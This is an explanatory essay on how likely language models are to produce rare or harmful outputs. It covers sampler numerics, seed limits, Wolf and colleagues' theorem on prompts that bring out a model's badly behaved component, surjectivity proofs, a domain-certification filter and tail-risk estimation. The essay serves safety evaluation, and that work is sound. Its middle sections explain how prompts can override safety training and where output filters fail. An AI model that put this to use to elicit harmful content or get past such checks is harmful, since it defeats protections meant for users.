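The choice of algorithm can depend on the number format. PyTorch's *torch.multinomial : fast-path for replacement=False (#39636)*, a code change description, describes a faster method for draws without replacement. In one CPU benchmark, the change cut the time for ten calls, each drawing 1,000 items from 500,000 weights, from 3.8 seconds to 0.07. The float16 version still took about 80 seconds because the CPU logarithm function did not support that format, so the program kept using the old method. Reader who want to know what a sampler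 can pick therefore need to know the hardware, the library version and the format of the weights, as well as the name of the function.

### A fault that made models look better

The noise ceiling has distorted published research. Zheng and colleagues found the fault in masked diffusion models, which do not write from left to right. Such a model starts with a text made entirely of mask tokens. At each of many steps, the sampler makes a random draw for every position still masked, which either leaves it masked or turns it into an ordinary token. More steps should bring the output closer to what the model has learned.

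Earlier work had found that, with enough steps, these models beat ordinary language models on generative perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text (lower is better). At about 50,000 steps the score fell below 15. Zheng and colleagues read the text and found passages that kept repeating the word "lane". Repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict.

They then changed the random numbers from 32 to 64 bits, and the variety of the text returned to normal. To check that the ceiling was the cause, and not some other effect of precision, they also ran a version with 64-bit numbers rescaled to have the 32-bit ceiling:

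| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit ceiling | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Entropy here measures how varied a text's tokens are. Each row averages only eight texts of 2,048 steps, so the small difference between the first and last rows means little. The large difference between those two and the middle row is convincing, because the last version differs from the middle one only in the ceiling. With the fault fixed, the masked models had a perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for ordinary models of the same design and training, so the masked models' reported advantage had come from the sampler.

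Zheng and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the distorted probabilities. Sort the tokens from least to most likely, with probabilities $\pi_1 \leq \dots \leq \pi_K$, and set $\pi_0 = 0$. Let $S_i$ be the sum of $\pi_i$ to $\pi_K$, and let $M$ be the ceiling. The sampler then picks token $n$ with probability

$$\pi'_n = \pi_n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta(i), \qquad \beta(i) = \frac{e^{(K+1-i-S_i/\pi_i)\,e^{-M}} - e^{(K+1-i-S_i/\pi_{i-1})\,e^{-M}}}{S_i}$$

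For $i = 1$, the second exponential is zero. No $\beta(i)$ is negative, so the factor multiplying $\pi_n$ never decreases as tokens get more likely. This shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, much as lowering the temperature does.

With only A and C in the vocabulary, the formula reduces to C's true probability times $e^{-(e^{18}-1)e^{-M}}$, which gives $3.0 \times 10^{-10}$, a quarter of the earlier figure. The formula's result is lower because it treats the noise as continuous up to the ceiling, whereas on the grid C gets exactly the highest value once in every 17 million draws. For D, the formula gives a positive probability, about $e^{-637000}$ times the true one, but D's probability on the grid is zero.

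### Why left-to-right text is less affected

Programs that run ordinary models such as Llama use PyTorch's sampler, which has essentially the same ceiling. Yet Zheng and colleagues found no notable numerical problem at 32 bits when a model generates one token at a time. Masked diffusion is affected more because its sampler draws from much smaller probabilities. In a run of 10,000 steps with the usual schedule, a position has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unmasked at the first step, and the sampler multiplies every token's probability by that chance. A word with a probability of 0.1% therefore has a probability of $10^{-7}$ in the draw, which the 24-bit grid reduces by about a quarter. For a word at 0.01%, the probability in the draw is $10^{-8}$, and the grid reduces it by about 98%.

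In left-to-right generation, the same two words have probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% in the draw, and the ceiling barely affects them. Zheng and colleagues' sampler for masked models gets the same benefit by first choosing which position to fill and then drawing a token for it, with the mask excluded from the options.

Finding no notable problem in ordinary text is only weak evidence that the sampler can pick rare tokens like C. Entropy and perplexity depend mostly on common tokens, so neither would visibly change if the sampler never picked tokens with probability below $10^{-8}$. Even if every token except the most likely one in a 100,000-token vocabulary were that rare, those tokens would together hold less than 0.1% of the probability.

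Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, look further into the tail by counting rare words in generated text. They define rare words using a cutoff of 4 on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic measure of how often a word appears in a large body of text. A score of 4 means about ten occurrences per million words, and their rarest band, below 2, contains words that occur less than once per ten million. Rare words make up more than a tenth of human text. By changing only the decoding rule, Yang and Pan could move GPT-2's share of these words from almost zero to 1.27 times the human rate, so drawing one token at a time doesn't generally suppress rare words.

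We can't tell from a count of rare words whether the sampler ever picks a token whose probability at that step is $10^{-8}$, because a word that is rare in the language can be likely in its context, as "Darwin" is after "Charles". Most of the rare words in a text probably had probabilities far above $10^{-7}$ when the model wrote them.

Yang and Pan mainly study a kind of diffusion model that draws no words until its last step. It works with vectors, and at each step it moves towards an average of the candidate words. When a rare word competes with a common one, the average ends up near the common one. In the largest version's text, the rarest words appeared at only 0.30 times the human rate, and no sampler setting Yang and Pan tried closed the gap. By the last step, each position had only 1.02 to 1.05 effective candidates left. The model had given the rare words a fair amount of probability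 partway through, but the program could not pick them because it made no draw at that point.

### Counting the seeds

The limits so far apply to one step at a time. Another limit applies to a whole text, because most programs get their random numbers from a formula. This formula, called a pseudo-random generator, starts from a seed, which fixes every number that follows. TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, documents this for its function *tf.compat.v1.random.stateless_multinomial*, which gives the same draws whenever a program calls it with the same seeds and shapes on the same hardware.

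Suppose a program resets its random generator from a 64-bit seed at the start of every reply, and everything else about the computation stays fixed. The prompt and the seed then determine the whole text. There are $2^{64}$ seeds, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so a prompt can have at most that many different outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token continuations. At least 81% of them are unreachable from a given prompt, even if every token has a nonzero probability at every step.

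A string of tokens can therefore be unreachable even if the sampler can pick each of its tokens, because some seed has to produce the right draws in the right order. If the generator behaves well, about $2^{64} p$ seeds should lead to a text with probability $p$. For the typical Penn Treebank sentence, with a probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-49}$, that is about $4 \times 10^{-30}$ seeds. Almost every ordinary English sentence of that length is unreachable, word for word, from almost any given prompt.

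This limit has little effect on what content the model can produce. Suppose all the wordings of some harmful instruction have a total probability of one in a billion. Some 18 billion seeds should then lead to one of them. The limit would only begin to matter for content with a total probability below about $10^{-19}$, and nobody could collect enough samples to see that. But a 32-bit seed allows only 4.3 billion outputs, fewer than the number of two-token continuations. About four of those seeds should lead to the one-in-a-billion content, and by chance there might be none.

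Programs can use 32-bit seeds without their users knowing. In *Duplicate results due to lack of entropy using multinomial without replacement?*, jeffc repeatedly shuffled the 26 letters of the alphabet with `torch.multinomial`. The 31,869th result was identical to the 1,375th. There are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to arrange 26 letters, so the chance of any repeat that early should have been around one in $10^{18}$.

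The code in the *Bug in torch.multinomial* thread suggested an explanation. Each time PyTorch needed a batch of exponential numbers on a CPU, it used one number from its main generator to seed a new generator from Intel's library. That library's function appears to accept only a 32-bit seed, even when PyTorch is generating 64-bit numbers. Frank objected in the thread that this reduces a generator with hundreds of words of internal state to a single-word seed. With only $2^{32}$ possible sets of noise, the chance of a repeat within 31,869 shuffles is about 11%, so jeffc's result is not very surprising.

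The bottleneck applied to each call separately. A program writing a long text makes a new call for every token, with a new 32-bit seed each time, so it could still produce far more than $2^{32}$ different texts. At a single step, however, the sampler could draw at most 4.3 billion sets of noise. Ignoring the noise ceiling, about 65 of them should pick token C. The expected number for D is 0.0004, so most likely none would pick D for that set of logits, whatever the precision.

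### What loosens the limit

Many programs do not reset the generator for each reply. A server may seed it once at startup and keep drawing from the same stream, so the point in the stream where a prompt's draws start depends on how many random numbers earlier requests used. This raises the number of possible outputs for a prompt. With $2^{64}$ seeds and $10^{15}$ starting points for each, there are at most about $1.8 \times 10^{34}$ different texts, still fewer than the $10^{35}$ continuations of seven tokens.

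Fresh entropy is unpredictable data that the operating system collects from physical events. Using it to choose a new 64-bit seed for each request does not raise the limit, because there are still only $2^{64}$ possible seeds. If the program instead uses fresh entropy for every random number, the draws at different steps become independent and the number of seeds no longer limits the possible outputs. The sampler can then produce any string in which each token is pickable at its step. The grid and the noise ceiling still apply, so a 24-bit sampler cannot pick D, however good its source of randomness is.

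The same seed can also produce different texts when the software changes. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the draws for a given seed may differ between versions. In PyTorch 2.0.0, according to the forum thread *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, drawing a single sample appears to be a special case, so the first token picked can depend on how many draws the program requests at once.

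Finally, the logits can vary between runs. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this at a temperature of zero, where greedy decoding replaces the random draw and should always give the same output for the same prompt. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different outputs, and the most common appeared 78 times.

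All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City". The answers split further at later tokens.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together, because the fastest way to divide up the work differs for small and large batches. A different order shifts the logits slightly. Users can't see or control how many other people are sending requests, so the result looks random to them. This variation is usually attributed to the GPU doing many calculations at once and finishing them in a varying order, but Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

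The company rewrote the three operations responsible (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each request's additions happen in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This strongly supports the explanation, at least for that model and server.

With this kind of variation, a seeded sampler can produce several texts from one seed. If each of 100 steps had two possible outcomes, the limit on the number of outputs could rise by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. The real increase would be much smaller, because most small changes don't alter the picked token. Such changes are also far too small to close D's gap of 30.

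Listing a model's outputs seed by seed therefore requires removing this variation first, which slows the server. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a deterministic version that had a better attention routine.

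## Asking whether some prompt would make the output likely

The first four checks assume a fixed prompt. A new prompt changes the logits at every step, so a token whose probability underflows after one prompt may be the most likely token after another. The decoding rule and the sampler restrict only the tokens that the program generates, so a user can type a prompt that the same program could never have generated.

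Nobody can try every prompt to find out whether any of them would elicit a given output, so researchers have looked for proofs instead. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions about the model and on what they count as an input.

### The model as a mixture of two parts

A model that rarely misbehaves may still contain a part that misbehaves often. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, build a theory on this idea, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentence it writes next. They then write the model's probability for a text $s$ as a mixture:

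$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. It is as if two authors shared the work and the bad one wrote a fraction $\alpha$ of all texts. Somebody who reads the start of a text can guess which author wrote it, and a prompt shifts the mixture in the same way. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad part are

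$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more likely under the bad part therefore gives that part most of the weight, so the next sentence probably comes from it.

The odds rise faster when the parts differ more. Wolf and colleagues call the bad part $\beta$-distinguishable from the good part if each new sentence the bad part writes has a log-probability that is, on average, more than $\beta$ nats higher under the bad part than under the good part, however long the text already is. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$.

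Their Theorem 1 assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero, that the bad part is $\beta$-distinguishable, and that its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

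The first term brings the odds to even, and the other two make the bad part dominate. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 1 nat per sentence, the weights develop like this:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

The odds are even after about 14 sentences, and for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the formula gives 18 sentences. The length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making $\alpha$ another million times smaller adds only 14 sentences.

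Suppose token D from the five-token example has a probability of 1/2 in the bad part and almost none in the good part. Since its overall probability is $9.3 \times 10^{-14}$, $\alpha$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{-13}$. If D keeps its probability of 1/2 in the bad part, a 30-sentence prompt at 1 nat per sentence raises its overall probability to about 1/3. The 24-bit samplers that could never pick D from the original prompt would then pick it in about one draw in three.

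Some common precautions only lengthen the prompt that the theorem requires. For example, if a program generates $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound on the prompt's length grows by $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences. When $\beta$ is 1, choosing among 100 answers adds fewer than five sentences.

### What the Llama measurements support

Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned Llama models on statements expressing a bad form of a behaviour and compared them with Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to behave well. They report two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

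In one experiment on agreeableness, the chat model represented the good part of the mixture. Its predictions stayed at least about 20 nats per sentence apart from the fine-tuned model's as the prompt grew, which suggests a $\beta$ of about 20. In another, the chat model represented the whole mixture, and its predictions converged on the fine-tuned model's within a few sentences. From the rate of convergence, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ was about 3, and the chat model's behaviour changed after roughly that many sentences. Adding the model's default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

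Across their experiments, they put $\ln(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30, so $\alpha$ is between $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $9.4 \times 10^{-14}$. These are about the probabilities of tokens C and D.

The second experiment is good evidence that a few sentences can change the attitudes a chat model expresses, but the first experiment shows why it is weaker evidence that the model is a mixture. If a model contains a bad part $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$, then $P(s)$ is at least $\alpha P_-(s)$ for every text $s$. The average gap between the two log-probabilities, added up over the whole text, cannot exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$, however many sentences the text has. Two sentences at 20 nats each make 40 nats, so $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4.3 \times 10^{-18}$, far outside the estimated range.

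Wolf and colleagues meant the chat model to represent only the good part there, and they prepared the fine-tuned models differently for the two experiments, so the results don't conflict. But the same chat model converged on one bad stand-in and not on the other. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model contains a particular bad part with a useful weight.

They also repeated the convergence experiment on a model without safety training and found a $\beta$ about five times smaller. They conjectured from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. For example, a model with $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 1$ needs about 7 sentences to reach even odds, while one with $\alpha = 10^{-12}$ and $\beta = 5$ needs fewer than 6. Two behaviours are too few to establish the conjecture. Both also concern attitudes, whereas a dangerous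 technical answer requires knowledge as well, which a prompt cannot bring out if the model never learned it.

### Why positive probability is not enough

Wolf and colleagues state their result, within their framework, for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". This result and the fact that softmax gives every output a positive probability do not together imply that some prompt can trigger any given output.

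A softmax model ignores its input if all the weights applied to the input are zero. Every token then has a positive probability that no prompt can change. If a bad sentence has a probability of one in a million, it has that probability after every prompt.

The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no persistent bad part. The probability of $n$ bad sentences in a row is $10^{-6n}$, so a part that wrote only bad sentences could have a weight $\alpha$ of at most $10^{-6n}$. This holds for every $n$, so $\alpha$ must be zero. If texts had a maximum length of $n$ sentences, $\alpha$ could be positive, up to $10^{-6n}$. But after a prompt of $n-1$ bad sentences, the bad part's weight would still be at most one in a million, and the text would have room for only one more sentence.

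Real language models respond strongly to their prompts, so this example is unrealistic. But it satisfies everything that softmax guarantees, so the conclusion must come from the theorem's other assumptions. Splitting the model into two parts is not enough either, since any model can be written as a mixture of two identical copies of itself, which respond identically to every prompt.

The difference between the parts may shrink as the prompt grows, as long as it shrinks slowly. Suppose the $k$-th sentence contributes $1/\sqrt{k}$ nats. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the odds become even after about 58 sentences instead of 14. If each sentence instead contributes half as much as the one before, starting from 1 nat, the total never exceeds 2 nats, so the guaranteed increase in the odds never exceeds a factor of about 7.4, however long the prompt is.

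Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that some prompt makes a kind of behaviour likely. The exact wording of a particular text could be just as rare in the bad part.

### Finding an input for every output vector

The network's structure might guarantee a suitable input without the assumption of a bad part. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether a trained network is surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from at least one input. The outputs they consider are the vectors the network computes before the output layer turns them into logits.

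In many transformers, each layer first normalises its input vector $x$, which rescales it to a standard size. The layer then applies some function $f$ and adds the result to the original vector:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Engineers call this design pre-layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that $g$ is surjective for any continuous $f$:

1. Normalisation keeps $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ inside a fixed ball, however long $x$ is.
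2. Since $f$ is continuous, its values on that ball have some maximum length $M$.
3. Choose any target vector $y$. An input with $g(x) = y$ is the same thing as an input with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.
4. The right-hand side is never longer than $\|y\| + M$, so it maps a ball slightly larger than this into itself.
5. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point is the required input.

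For a one-dimensional example, let $g(x) = x + 3\sin x$ and let the target be 10. The equation $g(x) = 10$ becomes $x = 10 - 3\sin x$, whose right-hand side always lies between 7 and 13. The two sides must therefore be equal at some $x$ between 7 and 13, which is about 7.36.

The same proof covers whole sequences of vectors. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, both with pre-layer normalisation, and a chain of surjective functions is itself surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that transformers of this kind are surjective almost regardless of their weights, so no training, including safety training, can be expected to remove the property. But they also show that attention without the normalisation and the added $x$ is not surjective for a sizeable range of weights.

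To make a token win, one can choose a long final-layer vector that points the same way as the token's output vector. This works if that output vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's output vector. In the earlier four-token example, Z fails this test because its output vector's dot product is 1 with itself and 4 with W's. Z can never win even if the network is surjective, so a surjective network can still have tokens that greedy decoding never picks.

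Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2 with 20 sentences of up to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. They also used 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. They searched by numerical optimisation for input vectors that would make the network produce each text, and found them for all 45. The search took about ten seconds per token. They warn that an output alone is therefore poor evidence that a model memorised a text, at least when somebody can choose unusual inputs.

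The demonstration confirms that suitable vectors exist and that a computer can find them, at least for GPT-2. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the input had ample room to encode the whole sentence. A single input vector contains hundreds of numbers, whereas specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16 bits.

### Inputs that nobody can type

People who use a language model send it tokens, and the program looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. GPT-2's table has only 50,257 vectors, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the proof requires that any vector in the space can be an input. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems assume direct control over the input vectors, "unlike typical LLM deployments".

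Their result is consistent with Du and colleagues' proof that a transformer's final-layer vectors all lie in one bounded region, because that proof covers only inputs made from token vectors and bounded position vectors. Almost all final-layer vectors are impossible to produce with typed prompts. This doesn't settle which tokens can have the highest probability, because a token needs only one suitable vector among those that typed prompts can produce.

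The demonstration also differed from ordinary generation, in which a language model receives a prompt once and then takes its own output as further input. The researchers instead chose a new input vector at the same position for each output token, so they controlled the network at every step.

Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem B.3 concerns a simple version of that process. The network reads a prompt, produces a vector $b_1$, reads $b_1$ as its next input, and produces $b_2$. They prove that this process is never surjective. Each layer adds a vector of limited length to its input, so a network with a fixed number of layers can move a vector by at most some distance $C$. Since the network starts from $b_1$ to compute $b_2$, the two must be within $C$ of each other, and no prompt can produce a pair further apart.

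The authors find this arguably reassuring, but it gives little protection against particular texts. In an output layer without biases, the winning token depends only on the direction of the final-layer vector. Two very short vectors can point in different directions and still lie within $C$ of each other, so the limit on distance does not exclude any pair of winning tokens. The theorem also feeds $b_1$ back into the network, whereas a real program picks a token and feeds back that token's vector. This leaves us without a proof either way about which texts typed prompts can produce.

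An input can also exist without being useful to an attacker. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that finding it may take too much computation, and that searching for an exact output requires already knowing that output. An attacker who makes a model reproduce a text they already have learns nothing from it. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the danger greater in robotics, where a person may know exactly which harmful movement they want a robot to make.

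### There are fewer short prompts than long outputs

A counting argument settles part of the question for typed prompts. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output, so there cannot be more distinct outputs than prompts.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{50}$ prompts of up to ten tokens and $10^{55}$ strings of eleven tokens. At least 99.999% of the eleven-token strings therefore have no prompt of ten tokens or fewer that makes greedy decoding produce them. Among 1,100-token strings, at most about one in $10^{500}$ has such a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens.

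This argument holds for any weights, however the model was trained, and also for a sampler with a fixed seed. Letting the user also choose among $2^{64}$ seeds has less effect than allowing four more tokens in the prompt.

The argument also applies to random sampling from the idealised model, as long as "likely" means above some fixed probability. After any one prompt, at most 100 different strings of a given length can each have a probability of 1% or more, because probabilities add up to 1. All prompts of up to ten tokens together can therefore give at most about 0.1% of eleven-token strings a probability that high. The rest still have positive probability in the idealised model, but no prompt that short makes them likely.

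The argument is of little use for judging safety, however, because almost all of the strings it excludes are gibberish, and it doesn't identify which strings a short prompt can make likely. Those strings include the correct 500-token answers that models routinely give to ten-token questions. They could also include a dangerous answer, and the user needs only one of its many wordings. If the prompt can be as long as the output, counting doesn't rule out any strings.

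### Bounding an output's probability over all prompts

Developers can get a guarantee that covers every prompt by adding a check outside the model. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose such a check for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that should answer only medical questions. They train a second, much smaller model only on text from the system's domain. This guide model does not receive the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot change the probability $G(y)$ that the guide model gives to an answer $y$.

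The program works as follows:

1. The large model generates an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens from the prompt $x$, with probability $L(y \mid x)$.
2. The program accepts the answer if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \leq kN$, where $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.
3. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

An accepted answer has a probability of at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ on each try. With at most $T$ tries, the probability that the whole system returns $y$ satisfies

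$$M(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

for every prompt $x$. If a prompt makes the large model too eager to write $y$, the program rejects $y$ every time, and its probability is exactly zero.

Suppose the large model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. For a medical answer, the guide model gives each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2, or 1 bit per token. For an answer about tax fraud, the guide model gives each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10, or about 3.3 bits per token. With $k = 2$, the program accepts the medical answer and rejects the tax answer. If the tax answer has 20 tokens and $T = 1$, the probability that the program outputs it can't exceed $(4 \times 0.01)^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$, for any prompt. A different prompt could make the program accept the tax answer only by lowering the large model's average token probability to 0.04 or less, which would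 keep the probability of the whole answer within that bound.

Emde and colleagues' guarantee depends on their program being able to return nothing. A program that always returns the best of several answers has to return a bad one when all of them are bad, so Wolf and colleagues' theorem still applies to it. The guarantee is also compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's proof, which covers the network but not a filter around it.

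Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. The large models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and the guide models 34 to 184 million. With the threshold set to reject 10% of suitable texts, 95% of the unsuitable test texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$ in all three domains. In the medical test, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability the unfiltered model assigned to the same text after an ordinary prompt. These results are strong evidence that the bounds are tight enough to be useful for those texts.

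The price is that the program also rejects good answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.4%. When Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that passed the filter, the score depended on how low they set the bound for every unsuitable test text:

| Largest allowed probability | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No bound | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
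| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

A developer also has to train the guide model, run it on every answer, and generate up to $T$ answers per request.

The bound applies to one exact text at a time. Limiting the chance of any forbidden answer would require adding up the bounds for all of them, which Emde and colleagues call intractable because there are too many and nobody can list them precisely. They instead report the largest bound in a finite test set. For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests per second come to about 315 million a year, so that limit is low enough for a single text. With a thousand forbidden texts, each at the limit, the service could return about 300 forbidden responses a year.

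The guarantee depends on the guide model not seeing the prompt, but this also causes errors. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a sensible reply to a question about tax reports but bad advice on how often to shower, and the guide model assigns it the same probability in both cases. A small guide model may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, so the method can keep a medical chatbot on topic without making its advice safe. The method helps a general-purpose assistant even less, because almost every subject is in its domain.

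## Estimating how often a rare harmful output would appear

Emde and colleagues' filter bounds the probability of one exact text, but a safety question usually concerns every reply that would do the same harm, however it is worded. The probability of getting some reply of this kind is the sum of the probabilities of all such replies, and it can be far larger than the probability of any one of them.

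### One text and its class

A harmful text of 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token has a log-probability of −400, so its probability is about $1.9 \times 10^{-174}$. A service that answered the same prompt a billion times a day would need about $10^{162}$ years on average to produce that exact text. But if all the replies that would do the same harm have a total probability of $10^{-9}$, the service would produce one of them about once a day.

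Both figures can hold for the same model and prompt. The class would need about $5 \times 10^{164}$ texts as likely as the first one, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ 200-token strings. An average of 2 nats per token is equivalent to choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens at every step, and 200 such choices give about $10^{174}$ texts.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of an exact passage from a memorised book with the total probability of its near-identical versions. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the book's exact next words with a probability of 14.31% under top-k sampling with $k = 40$. Two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 14.77% and 6.71%, bringing the total for all three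 to 35.79%. Greedy decoding produces one of the altered versions, so checking its output for an exact match would find nothing.

Even with Llama 1's small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ strings differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. That is too many to score, but most have a negligible probability. Cooper and colleagues therefore keep only about 20 of the most probable partial continuations at each step, extend them, and add up the exact probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. Because this sum can only leave strings out, it is a lower bound on the total probability of all strings that close. For some passages, the exact words had a probability of 0, while the near-copies together had a probability of more than 85%.

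This works for memorised text because a few strings account for much of the probability. The probability of a dangerous instruction can be spread over far more wordings, so researchers usually sample replies and use a second program, called a judge, to decide which are harmful.

### Why numerical zeros give little protection

Underflow applies to individual token probabilities, which are typically about 13.5% in the 200-token text. Even float16 rounds a probability to zero only when it is below about 1 in 34 million, so the text could contain many tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still be reachable without truncation.

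Numerical zeros come closer to excluding a class with a probability of $10^{-9}$. If every reply in the class had to begin with the same unlikely token, and all later tokens were likely, that first token would have a logit gap of about 20.7. A float16 softmax or a 24-bit sampler would then exclude the whole class. If the improbability were split equally between two tokens, each would have a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and neither would be excluded. The class also has many possible opening words, and numerical zeros would have to block all of them to exclude it.

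Truncation can have a larger effect, because top-p sampling at 0.95 may well discard a token with a probability of 1 in 32,000. But it too has to block every token sequence that would produce the harmful content.

### From a rate to a number of events

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose each user receives ten replies a week, for a total of 12 billion. If one reply in a billion were harmful in some particular way, users would receive about 12 such replies a week. At 100 replies per user, they would receive about 120.

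The rate in this calculation is an average over all replies, most of which answer prompts unrelated to the dangerous subject. If only one prompt in 10,000 concerned that subject and all the harmful replies came from prompts about it, an overall rate of $10^{-9}$ would mean a rate of $10^{-5}$ for those prompts. An estimate of the rate should therefore state which prompts it covers.

### What a clean test can show

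Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent replies and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This chance falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. A rate above $3/n$ would therefore produce at least one harmful reply in more than 95% of such tests. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

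| Rate per reply | Average events per day at a billion replies | Clean trials needed to bound the rate there |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 3 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 | 3 billion |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 3 trillion |

Measuring a rate takes many more trials than bounding it. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ observed events, so getting it down to 1% requires 10,000 events. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that means 100 million trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports errors of about 1% at failure rates from roughly 0.01% to 0.1% with far less sampling. Its method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

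The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials and a judge that recognises harm. It also applies only to the prompts and settings in the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much one reply per prompt can miss. They took 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) and counted the requests for which a model gave at least one harmful reply:

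| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. This judge is probably more accurate than that, because even if all of Olmo's flagged replies were mistakes, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. Most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen is therefore probably real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on those models' replies.

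### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can estimate a low rate with fewer samples. The tester draws replies from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful reply by how much less likely it was under the original model. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability for reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the second model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

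$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

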